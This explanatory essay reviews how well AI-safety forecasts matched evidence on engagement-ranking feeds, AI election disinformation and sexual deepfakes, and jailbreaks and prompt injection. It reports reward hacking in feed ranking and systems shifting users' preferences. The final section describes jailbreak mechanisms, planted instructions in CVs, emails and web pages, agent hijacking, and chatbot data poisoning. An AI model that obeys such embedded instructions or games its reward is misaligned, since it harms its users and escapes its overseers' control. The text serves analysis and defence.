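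### How safety researchers took up the case

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave feeds a prominent place in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping advanced AI under human control. He argued that a system that learns to maximize clicks can find out what a user likes, but it can also change the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. He suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so such a system would tend to make people more extreme. It would need no understanding of politics or people, only a record of which sequences of items led to more clicks.

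A small calculation shows how this could increase clicks. Suppose a reader has a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a calm article each day. A provocative one has only an 8 per cent chance of a click on the first day, but it makes the reader keener, which raises the chance to 15 per cent on every later day. Over ten days the calm articles get 1 click on average, and the provocative ones get 0.08 + 9 × 0.15 = 1.43. A system that maximises only the first day's clicks would therefore show the calm article, while one that maximises clicks over all ten days would show the provocative one.

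Many recommenders mainly predict the next response, but that doesn't guarantee they are safe, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They built a test in which one action lowers a learner's reward now and raises it at the next step. A learner trained only on immediate reward should never take that action. But when the researchers added an outer process that ran many learners side by side and copied the most successful, some began to take it. The outer process had selected for long-term results, which the inner training did not reward.

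Companies do something comparable when they test several versions of a feed and keep the one that brings back the most users. Krueger and colleagues proposed rotating the learners among groups of users, so that no learner benefits from the changes it caused. Their experiments used simple simulations, which show that the incentive can arise but not that it has arisen at any company.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described how the same kind of fault could lead to catastrophe. He argued that machine learning makes people much better at achieving what they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, but helps less with what they want, such as fewer crimes. He imagined this gap widening slowly until people could no longer control their own institutions. This catastrophe involves no AI escaping and no sudden jump in intelligence.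 Feeds and the training of chatbots on users' ratings look like early, mild instances of it.

Feeds were already causing trouble when Russell and Christiano wrote, so neither gets credit for forecasting that trouble, but they changed what counted as a safety problem. Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, later paid for one of the main audits of Twitter and led the largest independent feed experiment.

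### What the experiments found

That audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), measured what ranking adds beyond a user's own choices. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the platform's ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then judged both sets, shuffled together.

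The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. (A standard deviation measures how much tweets ordinarily vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.) Readers felt somewhat worse about their opponents after reading the ranked tweets. They also valued the ranked political tweets less than the newest ones, which is evidence against the defence that the system merely gives people what they want.

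Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets each user said they wanted. It was less hostile overall, but mostly because it dropped attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, so ranking by what people say they want would fix only part of the problem.

The audit measured people's reactions immediately after each tweet. The largest studies of whether feeds have lasting effects found almost none. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, changed the feeds of consenting users for about three months. One experiment showed people on both platforms the newest posts first, with more than 20,000 participants on each. Another removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. The last showed about 23,000 Facebook users roughly a third less content from like-minded sources. All three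 experiments changed what people saw, and the newest-first feed also reduced the time they spent on the platforms. The results, published in 2023, showed no detectable effect on polarization in any of the three.

The null results surprised many people because critics had widely blamed the feeds. One weakness of the experiments is that Facebook took emergency measures against misinformation around the election, which Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 had improved the ordinary feed used as the comparison. Another is that the experiments took the ranking away from people who had already used it for years.

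Gauthier and colleagues tested what difference that makes. In the summer of 2023 they assigned 4,965 users of X, formerly Twitter, to either the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on political attitudes, just as on Facebook, but switching it on did shift them. Among the roughly 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

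The likely reason is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was switched off. If so, experiments that only switch a feed off will underestimate its effects. This also resembles Russell's worry, since the feed had changed what its users later chose. But the result doesn't show that the system benefited from the change, and it concerns one platform under one owner. Neither switch had a significant effect on how much people disliked the other party.

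Changing which posts a ranked feed promotes can affect that dislike a little. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds during the 2024 US campaign. A language model picked out posts that expressed partisan hostility or contempt for democracy. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for some of the 1,256 participants and added more for others.

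Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Piccardi and colleagues found that those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Because the researchers manipulated the posts directly, this is strong evidence that a feed can affect such feelings. It doesn't measure the harm that engagement ranking has done, because the extension removed about 91 per cent of people's exposure to hostile posts, and a chronological feed would have included some of those too. Hostile political posts also drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, which counts against the theory that feeds spread hostility because it engages people best.

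The longest test so far suggests the same. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. Some promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and one added news from reliable outlets. On average, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees.

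Stray and colleagues note that this gap has been widening in the United States by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the change reverses roughly two and a half years of the trend, though that comparison makes 1.5 degrees out of 100 sound larger than it is. The altered ranking had no effect on well-being or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds more a day on X, so ranking posts this way does not necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform.

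### The 2026 verdicts

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported the decision alongside a verdict in New Mexico the day before. The award was $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and in July Meta appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

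The Los Angeles verdict is a legal finding about one person. A California civil jury decides whether a company's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in the plaintiff's injury. It doesn't estimate how many other children the same design has harmed, or how badly. The case also concerned addictive design in general, which includes features such as endless scrolling as well as the order of posts.

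The feed experiments can't confirm or refute the verdict either. They involved adults, focused mostly on politics, and lasted months at most, while the plaintiff's case was about growing up with these services.

### How much was a missed harm

By Facebook's own measurements, a ranking formula meant to encourage friendly conversation spread abuse and misinformation, and the company took more than two years to remove the formula's worst weights. This was reward hacking in a product used by billions of people, and safety researchers missed it. They had described the fault in general terms, while Pariser, Tufekci and an unnamed Facebook employee had looked at real feeds and worried about what they saw.

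It is much less clear that safety researchers missed a cause of political division. In the experiments that found any effect on how people feel about the other party, the effect was about two degrees on a 100-degree scale. Russell's stronger claim, that feeds make people extreme because extreme people are easier to predict, is plausible but has not been tested directly.

The small effects could still be misleading, because all these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals. If one participant in Warsaw gets a less angry feed, the Polish party still writes angry posts for everyone else, and that participant still lives among people who read them. Narayanan argues that no experiment on individual users can measure such collective harms. A better test would change the ranking for whole countries. Facebook reduced the reshare boost across Ethiopia and Myanmar in 2020, but for safety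 reasons and not as an experiment.

The harm to children is the hardest to score. Russell wrote about political views and Christiano about institutions, so if the Los Angeles jury was right about the cause, safety researchers had left out both who would be harmed and how. The number of children harmed this way is still unknown.

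## The forecast flood of AI political disinformation

From 2018 onwards, AI researchers warned that machines would soon produce disinformation (false information spread on purpose) cheaply and in huge amounts. They worried about written propaganda and about deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. The 2024 elections were the first big test, and researchers found far fewer political fakes than the warnings had suggested. Meanwhile, people were using the same tools to make sexual images of others without their consent, and that harm kept growing.

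### What the forecasters expected

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. It covered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years.

Their main argument was that AI would lower the cost of tailoring a message to its target. A fraudster can send one crude email to a million people, which is cheap but rarely works, or spend hours studying one person and write a message that seems to come from a friend. If AI did the studying and the writing, the fraudster could send tailored messages on the same scale as crude ones.

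Propagandists would gain in the same way. Brundage and colleagues described realistic videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks they never made, personalised disinformation for voters in swing districts, and bots that drown out real news with noise. They also thought good forgeries might help people dismiss genuine recordings. But they called these scenarios illustrations rather than definitive forecasts, and acknowledged that propaganda doesn't need AI and that the extent of bots' influence on public opinion was unclear.

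A year later, similar fears led OpenAI to hold back its language model GPT-2. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It released only a much smaller version at first, and called the decision an experiment.

Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions one at a time and looked for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) sorted possible attackers into three tiers: unskilled people, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and state-backed groups. Solaiman and colleagues monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They saw some people discuss misusing GPT-2 but found little sign that anyone was doing so. They thought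 press coverage of OpenAI's own announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. They concluded that the threat from less skilled attackers was less immediate than they had believed, though state-backed groups could be at work unseen.

OpenAI released the full model that November. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, people in a Cornell University survey rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, so holding it back would have achieved little. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that GPT-2 could learn to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, but few people seemed to want this capability.

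OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely once models wrote more reliably, and Solaiman and colleagues thought an easy public interface could let unskilled people use the models. From late 2022, ChatGPT offered both more reliable writing and an easy interface, so 2024 was a much better test of the forecast than 2019.

In January 2024, before that test, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk. A Washington Post headline in April, quoted by the Atlantic Council (2024), read "AI deepfakes threaten to upend global elections. No one can stop them." *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, cites a large survey in which 86 per cent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. A headline or a level of concern is hard to score because neither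 includes an expected number of fakes or changed votes.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that there would be no "misinformation apocalypse", and later checked that prediction in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

### What researchers counted in 2024

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, followed elections throughout 2024. It counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election and 11 in the French and European Union elections, according to Biometric Update's *Turing research discounts deepfake influence on elections as govts ramp up regulation*. Sam Stockwell, the lead researcher, told Parliament in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* that there was no conclusive evidence that AI falsehoods had meaningfully affected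 any result that year. Most people who saw the deepfakes already agreed with their message.

The institute found more viral AI disinformation in the US presidential election, though still a moderate amount. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a law firm's summary of that study, describes how two of the best-known fakes spread. A parody video of Kamala Harris peaked after Elon Musk shared it. The ten most influential accounts that passed it on belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans, and there was no sign of bots. Another fake showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Its ten most influential sharers included three news organizations and a fact-checker, and all four were trying to expose it.

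*AI-pocalypse Now* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) describes deepfake videos that promoted a "secret history" of Taiwan's outgoing president before the January 2024 election. Microsoft called the China-based operation the first confirmed case of a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign election. People quickly exposed the videos as fakes.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's worldwide database of election-related AI use. In 39 of them, nobody was trying to deceive. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used an AI copy of his voice to talk to voters.

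Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making a similar fake without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in any of the 39 deceptive cases. Many propagandists didn't use AI. Someone made the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his opponent's victory by cutting the word "not" from a video. In the US election, the News Literacy Project counted seven times as many fakes made without AI as with it.

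The estimate of a few hundred dollars per fake is less reassuring when someone wants to make thousands. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The recording took a street magician 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. A thousand fakes would cost $300,000 at $300 each, but $1,000 at $1 each. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that production was never the main obstacle, and AI doesn't make it any cheaper to get people to look at the fakes.

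All these counts miss any fakes that nobody noticed or recognised as AI. The German Marshall Fund's list for the same elections has 133 entries and WIRED's has 78, though the Fund's list starts earlier. Both totals are tiny for a year of elections worldwide, and even a list several times as long would not be a flood.

### The 2026 midterms

Experts renewed the warnings before the 2026 US midterm elections, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). This time American campaigns used deepfakes more openly. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an advertisement by the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee in which James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, seems to call "radicalised white men" the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. By June a conservative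 group had spent six figures on a campaign showing a fake Talarico singing in a dress, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). The newspaper found that campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents.

The first advertisement closely resembles the fake videos of leaders that Brundage and colleagues imagined eight years earlier. It came from a national party committee, so it is easier to trace and answer than an anonymous forgery, but it also has money and an audience behind it. These examples show that the practice is now acceptable to a major party, but not that it changed how people voted.

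### Why there was no flood

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that demand limits propaganda more than supply does. People look for stories that fit what they already believe. Someone who thinks a candidate is corrupt will share a blurry photo with the wrong caption, and even a flawless video won't persuade the candidate's admirers. More realistic fakes therefore have little added effect, and additional ones divide the attention of the same few partisans.

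Research on political advertising supports this. *Don't Panic Yet* cites an experiment in which about 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. It also cites a review of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, which found an average effect of zero on vote choice. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their argument best fits close, polarised national races. Stockwell thinks local elections are more exposed, because voters may have open minds about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers are watching.

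Weak demand is a better explanation for why fakes changed few votes than for why so few were made. If a fake costs a dollar, a propagandist might as well make thousands in case some work. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a reason why many don't. A hidden fake could land influencers and political consultants in court or ruin their reputation, so they often make their use of AI obvious or use it to promote their own side. In Indonesia, for instance, AI-generated images portrayed Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, as a likeable cartoon.

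Another possibility is that the warnings worked. The consultant behind the Biden calls faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody did it again. In September 2024 a US intelligence official told reporters that foreign governments were still behind in getting past the restrictions built into many AI tools, developing advanced models of their own, and targeting and spreading the content they made, according to The Washington Times (2024). The restrictions on AI tools exist partly because people had worried about misuse.

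But safeguards can't be the whole explanation. Meta released its LLaMA model openly in 2023, and Kapoor and Narayanan found no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion using it or any other language model. They also found much less impact than feared in every country that had voted, including India, Indonesia and the United States. OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 also explains little, since students had copied the model before the company released it in full.

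The warnings also did some damage. During the British campaign, people accused a real Reform UK candidate of being an AI invention because a profile picture looked edited, and the candidate received abuse. In the United States, some people claimed Biden's televised withdrawal from the race was fake.

The flood may also have come without anyone seeing it. Daniel Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that his 2021 forecast of AI propaganda had basically missed, but he still thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted. The counts would miss a great deal, because they consist mainly of images, video and audio that spread widely, whereas a personalised message reaches one person and AI text looks like any other text. Still, a large hidden effect on votes is harder to believe than a small one in a close race, because it would require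 unseen propagandists to succeed where well-funded campaigns mostly fail.

### Chatbots can change minds

AI can still be persuasive. *Don't Panic Yet* reviews experiments which found that conversations with a language model can weaken belief in conspiracy theories. In studies from 2025, such conversations also reduced concern about the HPV vaccine, increased support for action on climate change, and lessened prejudice towards undocumented immigrants.

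The models seem to persuade people by supplying facts and answering each person's objections. In the study of conspiracy theories, the model did not reduce belief in a real conspiracy, the CIA's MK Ultra programme. This suggests that it is easier to persuade people of something true, but a model can also pick true facts selectively to support a false conclusion.

The researchers paid people to take part in the experiments, which measure only what happens once a conversation has started. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that AI could match human persuaders person for person when people had to engage with it, but that traditional campaigning was much easier to expand. Suppose a conversation changes the votes of 3 in 100 people. In an electorate of ten million, a campaign that gets one voter in a thousand to talk to its chatbot reaches 10,000 people and gains 300 votes.

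That obstacle would shrink if the persuasion came from a chatbot people already consulted. In a survey of eight countries published in 2024, only 7 per cent of people used generative AI for news and information about politics, so the audience to exploit was small. Attackers have started trying to reach it anyway. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes "data-poisoning" attacks, which plant false material where chatbots will absorb it.

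Chatbots also mislead voters when no one intends them to. Kapoor and Narayanan note that chatbots often answer questions about elections incorrectly. Late in the 2024 US campaign, Google and OpenAI stopped theirs from answering such questions. Brundage and colleagues deliberately excluded accidents from their report, so their threat model does not cover voters who ask honest questions and get wrong answers.

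### The harm that grew

Sexual deepfakes were already spreading while Brundage and colleagues were writing. In late 2017 Reddit users began sharing pornographic videos in which software had swapped the performers' faces for other people's. When the company Deeptrace counted deepfake videos in 2019, the great majority were pornographic. During the 2024 British election, people made sexual deepfakes of female politicians, many of whom said they felt distressed and "sick". In January 2026 users of X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

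Brundage and colleagues mentioned the Reddit videos in a paragraph near the end of their chapter on political security. They treated the videos as an early sign that people would stop trusting video, and as an example of how websites can slow the spread of a technology, but did not discuss what the videos did to the people whose faces appeared in them. OpenAI's 2019 list of feared misuses included abusive content but not sexual images, which is understandable for a model that only wrote text. The Turing Institute did better. According to TechInformed, its warning before the British election listed online harassment through deepfakes among the risks.

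The early forecasts gave fraud much more prominence. Brundage and colleagues put personalised phishing and voice imitation in their opening summary, and OpenAI named phishing and impersonation. Four of WIRED's 78 cases were financial scams that used deepfakes of politicians, and Stockwell found more such scams around the 2025 elections.

The forecasters' attention to deception helps explain the difference. A political fake or a scam has to fool someone, but a sexual image can humiliate its victim even when everyone knows it is false. The Reddit videos were clearly labeled as fictitious, so they looked fairly harmless to anyone worried about false beliefs. Someone who makes such an image also doesn't need to change anyone's mind or reach a large audience, so the obstacles that held back propaganda don't protect victims. Boyarskaya and colleagues' conjecture predicts that forecasters will miss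 this kind of harm, which falls mostly on women and looks too small, case by case, to count as a disaster.

It may also be a political harm. Stockwell warns that further cases could make women less willing to stand for election. Deepfakes would then affect who holds office even if they changed no voters' minds.

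## Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Two ways of attacking AI systems have become common since 2022. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them.

Researchers had already been studying attacks on machine learning for years. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, counted more than 2,300 papers in six years. But much of that work concerned a different kind of attack, which began with tiny changes to pictures.

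### Pictures that fool a classifier

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories such as "car" or "ostrich". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that changes too small for a person to see can often change a classifier's answer, which most people would not expect. They searched for the smallest change that would make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer. After these changes, the classifier gave the label "ostrich" to pictures it had previously recognised correctly, although they looked the same to a person. Szegedy and colleagues called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

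The direction of the change matters much more than its size. In a test on handwritten digits, the software still got about half of them right after random noise had made them hardly readable to people. It got none right after a change designed to cause errors, though that change was less than a tenth as strong as the noise.

A simplified classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose it takes a picture of 10,000 pixels, adds up the brightness of the first half, subtracts the brightness of the second half, and answers "ostrich" if the result is above 50. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a photo of a car scores 0. An attacker brightens every pixel in the first half by 0.01 and darkens every pixel in the second half by 0.01. Nobody can see the change, but the score rises by 100 and the classifier answers "ostrich". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score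 by about 1.

An attacker usually designs such a change by computing a gradient, which measures how much each pixel affects the model's output. This requires access to the inner workings of the model or a similar one, because adversarial examples that fool one model often fool others. In one of the 2013 tests, pictures designed to fool one network also fooled a smaller one about a fifth of the time, while stronger random noise never did.

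Later researchers turned the discovery into a standard contest. The attacker receives a picture *x* with the correct label *y*, and chooses a change *δ* to

maximise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is, ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change, and *ε* is a small limit on that size. A defence does well if the model still labels most pictures correctly. These rules made defences easy to compare. As a threat model, they specify the route and conditions of an attack exactly, but leave out who would attack and who would be harmed.

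### The search for a real attacker

Five researchers in the field, including Ian Goodfellow, who had worked on the 2013 paper, asked what kind of attacker would follow these rules. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), they found much the same rules in well over fifty papers. They also looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to keep the change invisible, but found no convincing example.

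The most common example in those papers was a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over, which always works and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Pirates who stream boxing matches do have to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but they can make obvious changes, such as cropping the picture, because their viewers don't mind.

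Gilmer and colleagues also described looser rules, including one that lets the attacker submit any input. In one scenario, a voicemail or television advertisement makes a voice assistant unlock a security system or buy something. Carlini (2021), who had helped to break many published defences, likewise urged other researchers to attack real systems.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a company whose software detects phishing sites, fake web pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small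 number of the others and found decades-old tricks.

Apruzzese and colleagues argued that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, yet only three of the 88 papers they reviewed gave any cost in money. They accepted that they could not settle whether real attackers ever compute gradients, and an invisible attack might well go unreported. But *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still said there was no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade network intrusion detection software.

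### Talking a chatbot out of its rules

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* appeared a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose users were already sharing jailbreaks on social media. These users typed requests, some framed as elaborate role play, and kept the ones that worked, without seeing the model's internals or computing gradients.

Jailbreaks also differ from adversarial examples in their result. A fooled classifier makes a mistake, whereas a jailbroken chatbot competently does something it should have refused to do. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes of jailbreaks. Both can be illustrated with an imaginary film club whose chatbot must never reveal how a film ends.

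The first cause is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and also to refuse certain requests, and the two aims can conflict. For example, training rewarded the film club's chatbot both for writing thorough quizzes and for keeping endings secret. When a member asks for a quiz about a film, with answers, the chatbot gives away the ending because a thorough quiz covers it.

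Wei and colleagues call the other cause mismatched generalisation. A model learns language and facts from an enormous range of text, but it learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples. If all the film club's examples were about films, the chatbot may still reveal the ending of a novel. Real attacks often put the request in an unusual form that the model can understand but its safety training did not cover.

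Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design new attacks, and tried them on two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. They tested 32 harmful requests based on the companies' own safety tests, and 317 new ones that the strongest models refused when asked directly. The attacks succeeded on more than 96 per cent of the requests, including all 32 from the companies' tests. The attacks based on competing objectives stopped working when the researchers changed the details that should matter if that explanation is right, which supports it.

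These figures show how easily refusals failed, but they don't measure how much harm followed. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a failed refusal, without scoring its accuracy or usefulness.

The two-cause explanation is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it prominent but says the reasons for particular failures are not understood well enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks can succeed by combining several techniques that the model can resist individually, and presents this as support for mismatched generalisation.

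If Wei and colleagues are right, making models bigger won't prevent jailbreaks. Competing objectives come from what developers train a model to do, whatever its size. A more capable model can also follow more kinds of request, so safety training has more to cover.

### Instructions hidden in the data

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore that request and write a silly phrase instead, and the model wrote the phrase. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022).

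Prompt injection amused Willison at first, but by the end of the week, when he wrote *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he was worried. He knew how to stop the older injection attacks on websites but had "no idea" how to stop this one reliably. That year people used prompt injection to hijack a Twitter bot built on GPT-3. The case is in the AI Incident Database, where Apruzzese and colleagues had found no incidents from adversarial examples.

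SQL injection is the best known of the older attacks. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, the visitor can make the database carry out a different command by typing it into the "name" box. Sending the website's command and the visitor's text separately prevents this, because the database then treats the text only as data.

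Language models have no equivalent remedy, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A model receives the developer's instructions and the document it is meant to process as a single stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then predicts the next token. Nothing in that process separates instructions from data.

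David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to check whether applicants' CVs meet a job's requirements. One applicant adds a hidden instruction to approve the CV for interview, and the model may follow it. A human recruiter who found the instruction would know that the applicant had written it, and would probably reject them.

Developers can label the CV as data, or train the model to prioritize their own instructions. Both make an attack harder, but the model still doesn't inherently distinguish data from instructions. Blocking suspicious phrases helps little, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C therefore thinks that nobody may ever fully fix prompt injection. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to rely on SQL without protection, and he fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of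 their software.

### Agents with email, files and browsers

Goodside's translator could only write something silly, but an agent can do more damage because it can act. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An agent that manages someone's email has all three. A stranger can email it instructions to find and forward a confidential document. Without a way to send anything, the agent could not leak the document, though it might still delete it.

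Governments now give similar warnings. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published with cyber agencies from other countries, describes how a phishing email could lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In its notice of the guidance, ASD advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks and strictly control what they can access.

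The best evidence of how well current models resist attack comes from a public contest. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. Some models were much harder to hijack than others, and the more capable ones were not always safer. As with the pictures in 2013, some attacks carried over from one model to another. Attacks that beat the stronger defences were especially likely to work on weaker models, but the reverse was not true.

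Attackers outside such contests have also begun to use the technique. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay out cryptocurrency. That month *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described how four research teams had compromised agents within ten days, each in a different way but all by exploiting the same flaw. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. By August criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

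The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that Alibaba's cloud business had used prompts to ask visiting agents for data from their users' computers and for the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as a measure against abuse and said it would stop.

It is hard to tell from such reports how much damage prompt injection has done. Hidden text on a website is evidence that someone attempted an attack, and a researcher's demonstration is evidence of a weakness, but neither shows how often criminals succeed.

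Training models on more examples of attacks may not help much. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which this training made agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks can consist mostly of one attack repeated with small variations, so a model can be trained on thousands of examples that cover only a few kinds of attack.

### What the researchers missed

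Researchers had known since 2013 that a deliberately chosen input could make a model misbehave, but they mostly failed to foresee who would do this, how they would do it, and whom it would harm.

| | Adversarial example | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Someone who can compute gradients | The user | Anyone whose text the model reads |
| What they alter | A picture, very slightly | The wording of a request | An email, web page or file |
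| What goes wrong | The model gives a wrong label | The model gives an answer it should refuse | The model obeys the wrong person |
| Who may suffer | Often unstated | Whoever the answer helps to harm | The user or their employer |

The attacks were far easier than researchers had assumed. Anyone who can write a persuasive sentence can attempt a jailbreak, and can try again a minute later if it fails. The standard contest measured how small a change to an input could be and still fool a model, which hardly matters to a person who is free to type anything. The invisible attacks that researchers had worked to prevent have barely appeared outside laboratories.

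Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system. Prompt injection enters through the rest of that system, such as the inbox or the browser, so researchers could easily miss it.

Early researchers had a good excuse for missing prompt injection. In 2013 nobody could have hidden instructions for an image classifier in a picture, because a classifier can only output labels. The excuse was weaker by 2018, when Gilmer and colleagues described a voice assistant that obeys a television advertisement. This is close to prompt injection, because a stranger gives the command and the device's owner bears the consequences. They presented it as one scenario among many and doubted that it would work on real devices. Web developers, meanwhile,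 had spent two decades dealing with data that computers executed as commands. Willison came from that background and recognised the problem within a day of seeing Goodside's example.

Defenders of adversarial-example research can fairly reply that it predicted that defences would keep failing, which was more important than predicting the form of the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences newly accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and got around seven. Across three such studies, Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that were weaker than their inventors had reported. These studies showed that a defence that stops every known attack may still fail against someone who has studied it.

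This lesson has held up well. It applied to the chatbots that Wei and colleagues tested in 2023 and to all 13 models in the hijacking contest, even though language models work very differently from the image classifiers of 2013. Researchers who expected safety training to fail under pressure were right. But a company in 2022 could not have learned from this lesson that the danger might arrive in an email, or that its own customers would be the victims.

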